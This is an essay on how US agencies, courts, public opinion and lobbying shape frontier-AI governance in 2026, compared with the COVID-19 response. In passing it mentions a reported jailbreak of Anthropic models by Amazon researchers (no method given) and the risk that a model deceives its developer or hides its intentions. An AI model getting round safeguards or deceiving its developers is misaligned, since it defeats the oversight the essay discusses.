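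Although governments cannot choose what kind of AI crisis they will face, they can decide beforehand who will investigate it, how they will share information and which emergency measures they would accept. Chatham House therefore recommends investing now in AI safety institutes, networks of technical experts and agreements that governments can activate quickly. CAISI and similar bodies in other countries could provide the technical knowledge, but none has the authority over other governments that a shared response might require.

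## Agencies, legal powers and national-security framing

In the United States, governing frontier AI is mostly the job of agencies that had little to do with the COVID-19 response. They have different legal powers from the health agencies and supervise a few companies instead of a whole population. In 2022, when the security agencies had hardly used their powers on AI models, Chan was already citing their interest in AI as grounds for hope. By the end of 2026, the agencies had used those powers several times.

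### Who does the work

Federal agencies ran only part of the American pandemic response. The CDC tracked the disease and published advice, the FDA authorised tests and vaccines, and the rest of the Department of Health and Human Services bought supplies and declared emergencies. But the Constitution leaves most public-health powers to the states, so governors and mayors decided whether to close schools and businesses, and roughly 3,000 local health departments traced contacts and ran clinics. Any federal plan would have needed all of these bodies to carry it out and some 330 million people to comply.

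AI governance involves far fewer people than pandemic response. The Commerce Department controls exports through BIS and tests models through CAISI. The NSA and the Pentagon have expertise in cyberattacks and weapons, and the White House settles disputes between departments. All of them deal with the same handful of developers, who get most of their chips from a few designers.

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to stop every foreign national from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its newest and most powerful models at the time. Because the company could not reliably sort its users by nationality (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*), it withdrew both models from everyone within hours. Public access to Fable 5 did not return for 18 days (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*).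 No health official in 2020 could have changed what people did across the world by sending one letter to one company.

### Few companies to watch, and few to please

Because there are so few frontier AI developers, officials can study each one closely. An agency with 50 inspectors could assign ten to each of five developers. With the same number, the FDA would have had about one inspector for every five of the 245 laboratories that told it in spring 2020 they would use their own tests. Scrutiny as close as METR's eleven-week visit to Anthropic works only when there are few companies to visit.

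The small number of frontier AI companies also makes capture easier, meaning that a regulator comes to serve the industry it supervises instead of the public. The classic explanation, from the economists Mancur Olson and George Stigler, is that a small group with a lot at stake organises more easily than a large group whose members each have little at stake. Suppose a rule would cost AI companies $10 billion and save the American public $100 billion. Lobbying that lowers the chance of the rule by one percentage point would be worth $100 million to the industry. Each of five equal companies would gain $20 million, enough to hire a team of former officials, whereas each of 5,000 would gain only $20,000 and would rather let the others pay. The public has ten times as much at stake, but the same percentage point would cost the average American only about $3, so hardly anyone would spend an afternoon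 resisting the lobbyists.

AI companies also have influence that does not depend on lobbying. They hold most of the evidence about their own models, and governments often have to recruit from these companies to get staff who understand the models. The government is also a customer. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) lists agreements with eight AI companies, announced by the Pentagon in May, to use their systems on its classified networks. Officials may hesitate to shut down a model that their analysts rely on.

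Rasser argues that the June order was an example of capture. Security researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a way round the models' safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to the Treasury Secretary. The letter went out after about a day of hurried exchanges. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing, but it also develops its own AI models. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the flaw could help someone operate a cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the tester had exposed only a handful of minor vulnerabilities that the government already knew about. It is still unclear whether anyone independent checked Amazon's claim before the Commerce Department acted on it. Capture usually suggests leniency, but officials who depend on companies for their facts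 can also be too harsh, especially towards a company whose rivals supply those facts.

A government that deals with only a few companies can easily single one out. In March 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought limits on how the military could use its models. Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, celebrated the June order, and officials reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar cyber abilities. Rasser writes that officials needed a regular procedure for weighing the technical evidence, even if that evidence was sound. His case does not depend on whether the order was retaliation.

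His remedy is a new agency, established by Congress, that would review the security of every leading developer's models in the same way and would have its own funding and safeguards against capture. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a narrower proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, that would require companies to tell the government how they use AI to develop new models. A disclosure rule costs little to run when it covers so few companies, and it would make officials less dependent on what each company chooses to disclose.

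### Securitisation

In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), the international relations scholars Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde argued that an issue becomes a security matter when somebody with authority presents it as a threat to the survival of something valuable, such as a state or an economy, and an audience accepts that the threat justifies measures outside normal politics. They call this process securitisation. The threat may be real, but many real dangers are never securitised and stay with ordinary ministries and their budgets. A politician who declares an emergency has not securitised the issue unless the audience is persuaded.

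Politicians also used national-security framing for COVID-19. In March 2020 Trump called himself a wartime president, and he invoked the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to make companies produce ventilators. But pandemic measures needed the consent of the whole public, and many people stopped accepting the emergency within months. AI measures need the agreement of far fewer people. The officials who issued the June order had to persuade only each other and one company, and the only change the public had to make was to use a different model for 18 days.

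The theory also helps to explain how an administration opposed to AI regulation came to impose so much of it. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) recounts that Trump's officials at first gave AI companies a fairly free hand. The administration then issued an executive order on AI security on 2 June 2026 and a national-security memorandum four days later, both of which Klare takes as signs of a more cautious approach. The letter to Anthropic came the following week. The Commerce Department introduced a licence requirement for two frontier models in an afternoon, whereas a bill to license such models would have faced long resistance in Congress.

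What the government restricts depends partly on the threat officials have in mind. In June 2026 they were worried about foreigners using American models for cyberattacks, so the order covered only foreigners. American citizens could legally have kept using both models if Anthropic had been able to identify them. Restricting foreign access does not address the risk that a model deceives its own developer. An agency that sees foreign access as the main danger could, without contradicting itself, let American companies build an uncontrollable AI to beat China, as quanticle feared.

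Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde regarded securitisation as a failure to deal with a problem through normal politics, and generally preferred to return issues to ordinary debate. Many people who worry about AI think ordinary debate is too slow, as people also thought about COVID-19 in March 2020.

### What courts will allow

In September 2020 the CDC banned many evictions, reasoning that people who lost their homes would move in with others and spread the virus. It relied on a 1944 law that mentions measures such as fumigation and pest extermination. The Supreme Court ended the ban in August 2021 because Congress had not clearly given the CDC such a sweeping power. The Court reasoned similarly in January 2022 when it blocked the vaccine-or-test rule for large employers. The majority held that the workplace-safety regulator could deal with hazards of the job, but that COVID-19 was a risk people also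 faced at home and at school. That April a federal judge in Florida struck down the CDC's mask rule for planes and trains, partly because the agency had skipped public comment.

A company that objects to an export control cannot make that last complaint. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export controls from most of the general law on how federal agencies make decisions. According to govinfo's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, the exemption covers the duty to publish draft rules and take comments, the requirements for formal hearings, and the usual right to have a court review an agency's actions, with two exceptions, chiefly for penalties. The president must also notify two committees of Congress before amending the export regulations, but a letter to a single company does not amend them and so does not require this notice.

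BIS can impose a licence requirement by sending a company an "is informed" letter, which takes effect immediately and may stay confidential. It had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Rozenshtein describes the June order as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

Officials with this exemption can still lose in court, because judges have been willing to hear claims that export officials violated the Constitution or went beyond the statute altogether. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued, arguing that no law gave the Commerce Department this power.

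Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains why that argument is serious. Under the regulations, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country. But this requires a release of the technology, and someone who sends a prompt receives only an answer, not the model's weights or source code. BIS had long classified cloud computing as a service outside the regulations, and it said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release.

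The regulations do not treat showing a foreigner a program's object code, the version a computer runs, as this kind of export, even though engineers can laboriously work out the source code from it. The Commerce Department could argue that AI models are also open to copying, because foreign laboratories can collect huge numbers of a model's replies and train a copy on them, a practice known as distillation. But it is hard to see why this should count for AI models when it does not for other software. The letter also applied to foreigners of every nationality, although it cited a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China.

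Rozenshtein thinks the order had a plausible legal basis, at least in part. Weights are clearly technology, and a model's answers might be too if they contained information needed to build controlled hacking tools. But he points out that in January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which it would hardly have needed to do if existing law already covered remote access.

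Loveless takes a more favourable view of the order in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, arguing that if officials believe foreigners may be gaining access to dangerous cyber abilities, the cautious course is to stop the access first and settle the technical dispute afterwards. This makes sense for irreversible harms, though less so if there is no procedure for settling the dispute. Few pandemic measures could have stopped anything so abruptly. Meanwhile, the companies were in what Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* calls a regulatory grey zone, where neither they nor the government clearly understood who was responsible for foreign access to models.

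The June order was legally much like the eviction ban, since in both cases an agency applied an old power to something its drafters had probably never considered. The main difference is that landlords could challenge the ban through the ordinary procedure for contesting agency action. Health agencies had formidable powers wherever Congress had written them for the purpose, so the comparison does not show that health law is weak and security law strong. Congress left emergency use authorisations to the health secretary's discretion, which makes them very hard to challenge in court. The secretary could also shield makers of vaccines and tests from almost all lawsuits over injuries, and Congress barred courts from reviewing that decision.

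These powers did not guarantee good decisions. No court was blocking the FDA during the testing shortage of February 2020. In England, the businessman Simon Dolan challenged the first lockdown, and the Court of Appeal ruled in December 2020 that ministers had acted within their powers under a 1984 public-health law. Despite having this authority, the government delayed locking down against the Alpha variant later that month, as Krakovna complained.

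Strong legal powers remove one cause of failure, which mattered most for the pandemic measures of 2021 and 2022. The failures that Yudkowsky and Krakovna emphasised happened earlier and had other causes. An AI agency that courts cannot easily stop will carry out both good and bad decisions more effectively.

### The NSA and code-breaking research

Security agencies also have non-legal advantages that may help them do better than health agencies. Both parties usually fund them generously, some of their staff know the subject very well, and companies want their goodwill. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes the NSA as the only federal agency with the skills and people to attack leading AI models in tests. The NSA's work on encryption in 2026 is the best evidence so far that such expertise can lead to early action.

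Encryption keeps bank transfers, passwords and private messages secret by relying on mathematical problems that are supposed to be too hard to solve. Starting in the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the NSA and CAISI that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics of breaking encryption. The companies had not broken it but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the results.

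Two unnamed people told Reuters that all three companies had paused the research at the NSA's request (The Jerusalem Post, *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*). One said that Anthropic's work had been on hold since October and that Google's had nearly stopped in November. On 2 December the NSA publicly urged organisations to switch to post-quantum cryptography, newer encryption that should withstand quantum computers. Three days later Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. The two companies said they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, had promptly told the government, and had consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They had also restricted access to the findings and planned to move their own systems to the newer encryption by mid-2027.

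Officials were much better informed than the FDA had been about test kits in February 2020. The NSA heard about the danger directly from the companies, months before the public did. It also asked for something costly and apparently got it without a law or court order. VandeHei, who is often critical of AI governance, calls this "smart, proactive thinking".

However, most of the details come from anonymous sources, and VandeHei found it unclear whether every company had paused. Anthropic and OpenAI did not announce a pause in their joint statement. Citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, they argued that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries.

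Encryption also suits the NSA unusually well, because the agency's ordinary work is making and breaking codes. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to make decisions about code-breaking research, but called encryption something of a special case because the government has such a strong interest in it. The NSA has no comparable record of judging whether a model is hiding its intentions. Its handling of encryption, even if successful, is therefore a weak guide to how it would deal with other dangers from AI.

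Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to catch. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several, which he likens to a secret regulatory regime. Outsiders cannot tell whether officials stopped the right models. Laboratories complained about the CDC's faulty test kits almost at once, but when officials make a mistaken decision about an AI model in secret, the only critic is a company with an obvious interest in the result.

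Officials also gave the public conflicting messages about encryption. On 2 December the NSA called the discoveries a significant threat to systems that protect sensitive information. The same day it joined two other federal bodies in saying there was no immediate and widespread threat, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Both claims could be true, but outsiders could not check them because nobody had named the affected algorithms. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply after the announcement. The early advice on masks had caused similar confusion.

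The NSA also has a conflict of interest, because it both protects American systems and breaks into foreign ones. It can have good reasons to keep a flaw secret. The WannaCry software of 2017 spread using a hacking tool widely believed to have been stolen from the NSA. According to Reuters, the agency is now considering requiring companies to show it any significant code-breaking discovery first. It would then have to choose more often between warning defenders and keeping a discovery secret for its own use.

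Other rules under consideration would require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work and limit what commercial users of AI can learn about weaknesses in encryption. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or which agency would enforce them. In the 1990s the government tried to control the use and export of advanced encryption programs and eventually gave up. Industry leaders and independent experts say the new restrictions would harm national security (Geller, 2026, *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*).

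A clearance requirement could exclude people whose help the government needs. Much of the expertise on AI and cryptography is in companies and universities, where many researchers are foreign nationals, who usually cannot get an American clearance. Rozenshtein made the same criticism of the June order, which applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Some of them might have been the right people to repair the safeguards that worried the government.

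When officials can use a power as they like, they can also trade it away. Both sides in the June dispute wanted a quick settlement, and in late July Rasser wrote that the country still had no trusted, standard process for evaluating such risks. A company that knows this has good reason to negotiate with whoever signed the letter. The problem is larger with chip controls, because a president can offer to loosen them in trade talks with China.

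### The task force and the federal workforce

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a task force to coordinate federal work on AI, which he calls "super intelligence". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the task force and oversees the NSA and the other intelligence agencies. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the other members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff. VandeHei thinks the NSA's hidden work on AI almost certainly influenced the choice of Clayton.

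Clear leadership might have helped in 2020, when states set their own policies and federal officials gave mixed messages. But the task force has no licensing power, so it has to work through departments such as Commerce. Trump also told it both to keep America ahead in AI and to protect the public. The Atomic Energy Commission had similar dual duties for nuclear power, and Congress abolished it in 1974 largely because promoting the industry had interfered with regulating it.

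Clayton took office as Director of National Intelligence in August 2026, after a career that included chairing the Securities and Exchange Commission and serving as US attorney in Manhattan (ODNI, *Jay Clayton Sworn In As Director Of National Intelligence*, 2026). His experience of financial regulation may be useful, because AI regulation could closely resemble bank regulation before 2008. But he is neither an AI specialist nor a career intelligence officer, and he will need people who can tell him whether a company's technical claims are true.

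Kupor said in November 2025 that about 317,000 employees had left the federal government that year, while it had hired 68,000. Clayton's predecessor, Tulsi Gabbard, announced plans in August 2025 to cut the intelligence director's own office by more than 40 per cent. CISA, which ordered the PHP fixes in October 2026, lost about a third of its staff during 2025. National-security framing did not protect these agencies from cuts. Federal News Network's *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it*, a commentary from October 2026, urges the government to start rebuilding its expertise at once.

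Headcount is a crude measure of how well the government can supervise AI. A contact-tracing programme needs thousands of ordinary staff, whereas an office that examines a few frontier models may need only a few dozen exceptional people. The government could in principle replace that many quickly. In December 2025 Kupor's agency launched the US Tech Force to recruit about 1,000 technologists, mostly for two-year terms. But AI companies pay far more than the civil service, and specialists who have just seen colleagues lose their jobs may be reluctant to apply. Short terms also make regulatory capture more likely if staff expect to work next for the companies they are examining.

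Britain has kept more of its expertise outside the security agencies. Its AI Security Institute belongs to the science department, recruits from AI companies and universities, and tests models by agreement with their developers. In February 2025 ministers changed its name from the AI Safety Institute to emphasise threats such as cyberattacks and weapons, a change Buzan and his co-authors would recognise as an attempt at securitisation. The institute nevertheless continued to publish many of its findings, so other researchers can check them. Unlike the US Commerce Department, it has no power to order a company to withdraw a model.

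## Public attention, party politics and lobbying

The public and politicians paid a great deal of attention to COVID-19 because it closed schools and emptied offices, whereas security agencies made many of their decisions about AI in 2026 out of public view. Less attention could help AI governance by letting experts work without party conflict, but it could also do harm by leaving AI companies as the only outsiders who take part.

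### Quiet politics and the attention cycle

*Quiet Politics and Business Power* (Culpepper, 2011) argues that organised business usually gets its way when few voters are paying attention. The book compares corporate control in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan, including the rules on hostile takeovers. The rules differed, but managers in each country mostly got the ones they preferred. According to *Quiet politics* (2011), a review of the book, the differences came from business conditions in each country, not from what political parties wanted.

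Managers won through skilled lobbying and legislators' deference, which Culpepper considers more important than campaign donations. A politician gains little by fighting an industry over a technical rule that voters have never heard of, and often depends on that industry to explain the rule. Executive pay was different because it angered voters. Culpepper concludes in the last chapter, *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, that "business power goes down as political salience goes up."

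The economist Anthony Downs's 1972 essay *Up and Down with Ecology* describes a five-stage cycle of public attention to a problem. At first, only experts worry about it. Then some event alarms the public, and people feel confident that society can solve the problem. In the third stage, they discover what they would have to give up to solve it. Many then become discouraged or bored, and attention shifts to another issue. In the last stage, the problem gets only occasional attention, but the agencies that politicians set up at the peak keep operating. The US Environmental Protection Agency, for example, dates from 1970 and has outlasted the public concern that led to its creation.

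Downs expected this pattern when a problem hurts a minority and arises from something that benefits many people. AI fits that description fairly well so far. If the cycle applies, supporters of AI regulation will have a short time to pass laws and will need to have drafted them beforehand.

These accounts allow opposite predictions about the effect of low public attention. If officials understand a problem and no powerful group opposes them, low attention protects their work because neither party has a reason to take sides. If an industry does oppose them, low attention removes the only force that could outweigh its lobbyists. More attention weakens the industry but also gives the parties something to fight over, which is mostly a problem when their voters disagree. Regulators therefore do best when many voters care about an issue and few disagree on it. COVID-19 drew wide attention, but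 voters soon divided over it. For years, voters mostly agreed about AI while paying it hardly any attention.

Companies and campaigners can also influence how much attention an issue gets. Morgan and Ibsen's *Quiet Politics and the Power of Business*, which introduces a set of papers on Culpepper's idea of quiet politics, stresses that no policy area is naturally quiet or noisy. Culpepper's *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (2021), in the same collection, concludes that quiet politics has survived a decade of noisy populism. Even if AI becomes a major election issue, few voters will follow an argument about how an agency should define a dangerous model.

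### How the pandemic became partisan

Americans divided over COVID-19 within weeks. By July 2020, 85 per cent of Democrats and 46 per cent of Republicans told the Pew Research Center that the virus was a major threat to public health.

Behaviour also differed by party. In *Partisan differences in physical distancing are linked to health outcomes during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2020), Gollwitzer, Martel and colleagues used location data from about 15 million smartphones a day to measure physical distancing in each US county, meaning how much people reduced their movement and their visits to non-essential businesses. From March to May 2020, counties that had voted for Donald Trump in 2016 distanced 14 per cent less than counties that had voted for Hillary Clinton. Partisanship predicted distancing better than local case numbers, population density or income. The gap grew over time, although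 the researchers had expected it to shrink as the danger became clearer, and it persisted where stay-at-home orders were in force. Infections and deaths later rose faster in the counties that had distanced less.

Wallace, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Schwartz (2023) matched some 538,000 deaths in Florida and Ohio to voter registrations, because county averages cannot show how individual Republicans and Democrats behaved. After they adjusted for age and state, registered Republicans and Democrats had similar excess death rates until vaccines became available to all adults in spring 2021. From then until the end of the year, the rate was 43 per cent higher among Republicans. The researchers did not know who had been vaccinated, but the timing makes differences in vaccination a likely cause.

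The US government delivered the vaccines, but it could not make people take them. Political conflict can therefore damage a pandemic measure both when legislators or governors decide whether to adopt it and when the public decides whether to comply.

### What Americans think about AI

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys about AI with different wording. All five used random samples rather than volunteers, and all found more negative views than positive ones. In a Pew survey from June, 52 per cent were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, 9 per cent were more excited than concerned, and 37 per cent chose the middle answer. The ratio of concerned to excited people had risen from about two to one in 2021 to more than five to one.

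*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on a poll of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a research centre in Chicago, from 24 to 28 September. Sixty-four per cent thought AI was developing too fast in the United States, and 8 per cent thought it was developing too slowly. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and the shares were similar in both parties. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that Republicans put more weight than Democrats on economic growth and competition with China, while Democrats cared more about environmental harm.

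The most alarming figure comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, which asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Thirty-eight per cent were very concerned and 35 per cent somewhat concerned. Roser takes this to mean that 73 per cent of Americans believe there is a risk. That is a fair reading, but people can worry about something they think improbable, and the wording "could potentially" encourages them to report such worries.

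Stricter poll wording produces much lower numbers. In October, 33 per cent said there was a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI, according to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026). In a poll of 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June, 27 per cent called extinction from AI likely (Jain, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 2026). But 6 per cent of voters put AI among their two most important issues. Of the voters who thought AI would probably wipe out humanity, more than nine in ten ranked at least two other issues above AI.

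Jain suggests that the danger will stay theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives, and that opinion could then change quickly, as it did with abortion. Before the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* in 2022, polls showed that doing so would be unpopular but gave little idea of how much it would hurt Republicans. Politicians who take the 6 per cent figure as permission to ignore AI could make the same mistake. The figure also predates the warnings about rogue AI agents that preceded the Quinnipiac poll, so salience may have been higher by the autumn.

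Voters' support for regulation is broad but largely untested. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86 per cent wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9 per cent were opposed. Given four options for the pace of development, 30 per cent chose to stop work on powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, and 47 per cent chose to slow down. Respondents had not yet seen a year of advertisements about what such rules might do to their jobs or savings, and Downs would expect their enthusiasm to fade once they had.

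### Two predictions about politicisation

Wei Dai predicted in 2020 that AI risk would become politicised, and Chan thought in 2022 that AI was less politicised than COVID-19. Chan's description was accurate and remained so for several years. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that in 2023, 42 per cent of liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives were worried about AI causing the end of humanity. In a survey published by the University of Wisconsin–Madison in July 2026, 85 per cent of Democrats and 84 per cent of Republicans still saw AI as at least somewhat risky for society.

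Wei Dai's prediction has also begun to come true. In YouGov's more recent figures, 61 per cent of liberals and 44 per cent of conservatives worry about AI ending humanity. Nearly all of the change was among liberals. A YouGov (2026) poll at the start of June found a five-point gap between the parties on whether AI was advancing too quickly, and an AP-NORC poll in September found a 22-point gap. Differences in the pollsters' methods and wording may explain some of that increase.

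The division between the parties depends on the subject. Public Citizen (2026), an advocacy group that favours regulation, cites a 2025 Gallup survey in which large majorities of both parties wanted the government to maintain safety rules even if AI developed more slowly. The parties disagreed more about foreign policy in a May poll by Fox News (2026), in which six in ten Democrats wanted to coordinate AI regulation with other countries and six in ten Republicans wanted the United States to act alone.

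| Question | Date | Democrats | Republicans | Gap (points) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government should keep AI safety rules, even if AI develops more slowly | September 2025 | 88% | 79%* | 9 | Public Citizen |
| AI is advancing too quickly | 29 May–1 June 2026 | 71% | 66% | 5 | YouGov |
| More concerned than excited about AI | June 2026 | 56% | 49% | 7 | Roser |
| AI is developing too fast | September 2026 | 76% | 54% | 22 | Labow |
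| AI is bad for society | October 2026 | 63% | 47% | 16 | ABC News |
| High risk of human extinction from AI | October 2026 | 40% | 24% | 16 | ABC News |

*Also the figure for independents.

These gaps are all well below the 39 points that separated the parties on COVID-19 in July 2020. They could grow, because people often take their views from politicians they trust, and Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax", as ABC News notes. Some Democrats may be worried mainly because Trump is in charge of AI policy. If so, the gaps could shrink or reverse under a Democratic president.

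Neither party has much to gain from AI as an issue yet. In the AP-NORC poll, 67 per cent of adults disapproved of how Trump was handling AI, but only 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more on it, while 21 per cent trusted the Republicans more and 39 per cent trusted neither. A politician from either party could still take up AI safety without annoying many supporters, whereas by the end of 2020 few Republican politicians could support mask mandates without annoying many of theirs.

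### The midterms

Debate over AI in the November 2026 midterm elections was mostly about data centres, the large buildings full of chips that run AI models. ABC News found in October that about two-thirds of Americans opposed building new data centres in the United States, and even more opposed having one in their own community. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that large majorities of voters also opposed having one locally. But *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge* (Knox, 2026) reports that voters were most concerned about the economy, and that they heavily preferred Democrats on that and almost every other issue.

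Data centres suit election campaigns because people can see them and associate them with higher electricity bills. However, a candidate can promise to block one without a view on how to test frontier models. Local opposition may slow the growth of computing power somewhat, but it could also use up public attention on land and water. A company might meet complaints about bills by paying for its own electricity, and the issue could then fade without any change to the rules on dangerous models.

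AI companies and investors prepared for the elections more than a year in advance. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs with more than $100 million in initial commitments. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. The network opposes state AI laws and wants a single, lighter federal standard. Meta set up its own super PACs.

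The model was Fairshake, a group of super PACs funded by the cryptocurrency industry in the 2024 elections. It spent about $10 million on advertisements against Katie Porter, a Democrat running for the Senate in California, who lost in the primary. Other candidates could conclude that criticising the industry was dangerous, but voters learned nothing about cryptocurrency policy from the advertisements, which did not mention cryptocurrency. An industry can thus spend heavily on an election without drawing public attention to its own issue.

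Supporters of regulation also have money. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates from both parties who favour AI safeguards. The cryptocurrency companies had no comparable opponent within their own industry. By September, the leaders of some frontier AI companies were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, according to Ortutay and Sanders. The managers Culpepper studied mostly wanted the same thing, whereas AI companies disagree in public, which gives politicians a choice of expert advice and makes it harder for them to simply defer to the industry.

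Company support for regulation can still be self-serving, since a large developer can afford to comply with rules that a smaller rival cannot. The election spending may also matter less than it appears if Culpepper is right that lobbying and deference are what count. In late September 2026, when concern about AI was very high, Trump met technology leaders at the White House and said they had signed a "constitution" to police themselves. In the Quinnipiac poll, published the next day, 86 per cent supported requiring companies to meet independent standards.

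### A virus has no lobby

During the COVID-19 pandemic, restaurants, airlines and gyms lobbied against particular restrictions or for compensation, but they would all have been better off if the virus had disappeared. AI developers, by contrast, want their product to spread. They also have allies who would lose something if it did not, such as the construction workers who build data centres and anyone whose pension fund holds technology shares.

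AI companies' most important allies may be their users. Although 57 per cent of Americans told ABC News that AI was bad for society, 50 per cent said it was good for them personally, including 57 per cent of Republicans. Uber showed in 2015 how a company can turn its users into a lobby. When New York's mayor proposed a cap on its growth, Uber changed its app to show riders the long waits it predicted under the plan and invited them to complain to the city. The city dropped the proposal within days. The tactic only delayed a cap, which the city passed in 2018 after further years of congestion and falling drivers' incomes. A three-year delay in AI policy would do much more harm.

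Pandemic rules and AI rules also put their costs on different people. In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), James Q. Wilson classified policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on many people or a few. Lockdowns had large costs and benefits for almost everyone, which Wilson called majoritarian politics. Rules on frontier AI developers would put most of the direct cost on a few companies and spread the benefit over everyone, which he called entrepreneurial politics. Such rules seldom pass unless someone outside the industry, such as a campaigner or a senator, uses a scandal to rouse the public. The lawyer Ralph Nader did this for car safety, and Congress passed a major safety law in 1966, after General Motors hired detectives to investigate his private life.

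A frontier AI rule is harder to pass than a public-health order, which governors could issue by decree in March 2020, but easier to enforce because few companies have to comply. If Republicans came to distrust AI regulation as much as they distrusted mask mandates, Congress might never pass a law, but voters could not weaken an existing one by ignoring it.

This advantage has limits. Once a capable model's weights are public, thousands of people can run it, so a rule on its use would need much wider compliance. If limits on frontier models lowered share prices or delayed a popular product, many more people would also have a reason to object, and the industry would publicize these effects.

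### The opposite lesson from COVID-19

Some critics of pandemic policy also use it as evidence about AI, but they fear that governments will do too much. Bate makes this argument in *How a Techno-Optimist Became a Grave Skeptic*, written for the Brownstone Institute, which opponents of lockdowns founded in 2021. Bate accepts that AI may be dangerous but argues that COVID-19 showed how institutions behave when they think the stakes are existential: officials chose extreme measures based on worst-case models, treated dissent as immoral and seldom admitted mistakes. Bate expects fear of AI to produce permanent emergency powers over computing and research. In Bate's view, private companies at least face competition and lawsuits, whereas a government acting to prevent a hypothetical catastrophe can defend any failure as necessary.

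Ngo drew some hope from the same willingness to restrict. Ngo and Bate agree on much of the evidence but disagree about whether restriction would be good. Bate's argument therefore fits poorly with the pessimism of Yudkowsky and Soares, who think governments will not restrict AI effectively at all. Bate's fear and theirs can still both be justified if governments choose the wrong restrictions, as the FDA did when it held back working tests.

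Bate is right that secrecy makes mistakes harder to correct, and the government's hidden reviews of AI models in 2026 are a good example. But governors lifted their stay-at-home orders, courts struck down several federal measures, and the national public-health emergency ended in May 2023, so most of the American record does not fit the claim that authorities rarely give up extraordinary powers. The threat of lawsuits also gives AI companies too little reason to prevent the worst disasters, because a company worth $1 trillion cannot pay for $10 trillion of damage.

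*AI Panic & COVID*, a September 2026 column in The Patriot Post by the conservative activist Gary Bauer, presents a more partisan version. Bauer concedes that AI has dangers but suspects that Democrats and the media were spreading panic to win the midterms, as he says Democratic governors had used the virus as an excuse to close the economy. Many Republican governors also issued stay-at-home orders, and Ohio's Mike DeWine, a Republican, was among the first governors to close schools statewide. The column is weak evidence about AI policy, but it illustrates how AI could become as partisan as COVID-19, since someone who already believes that the pandemic was a pretext can apply the same story to AI without learning anything about AI.

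Resentment of pandemic rules led legislators in at least 26 US states to limit public-health powers by September 2021, for example by restricting how long an emergency order could last. Distrust of government has not yet led to similar limits on AI regulation, and many people evidently want more regulation from a government they do not expect to do it well. In a January 2026 Fox News poll, 63 per cent of voters lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, a share that had hardly changed since 2023. Yet in a February and March survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), 65 per cent said the government had done too little to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents.

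The public trusts AI companies even less. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74 per cent had little or no trust in their leaders. This may explain why independent testing is so popular, since it relies on neither politicians nor chief executives. A testing body with a reputation for independence might win support that a new federal department could not.

Lawmakers could address Bate's concern about permanent powers by giving an AI regulator's emergency powers an expiry date, as some states did with public-health orders. Congress would have to vote to renew them. But if Downs is right about attention, the vote could easily come after the public had lost interest, when industry lobbyists would be among the few people still following the issue.

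## Export controls on AI chips, 2022 to 2026

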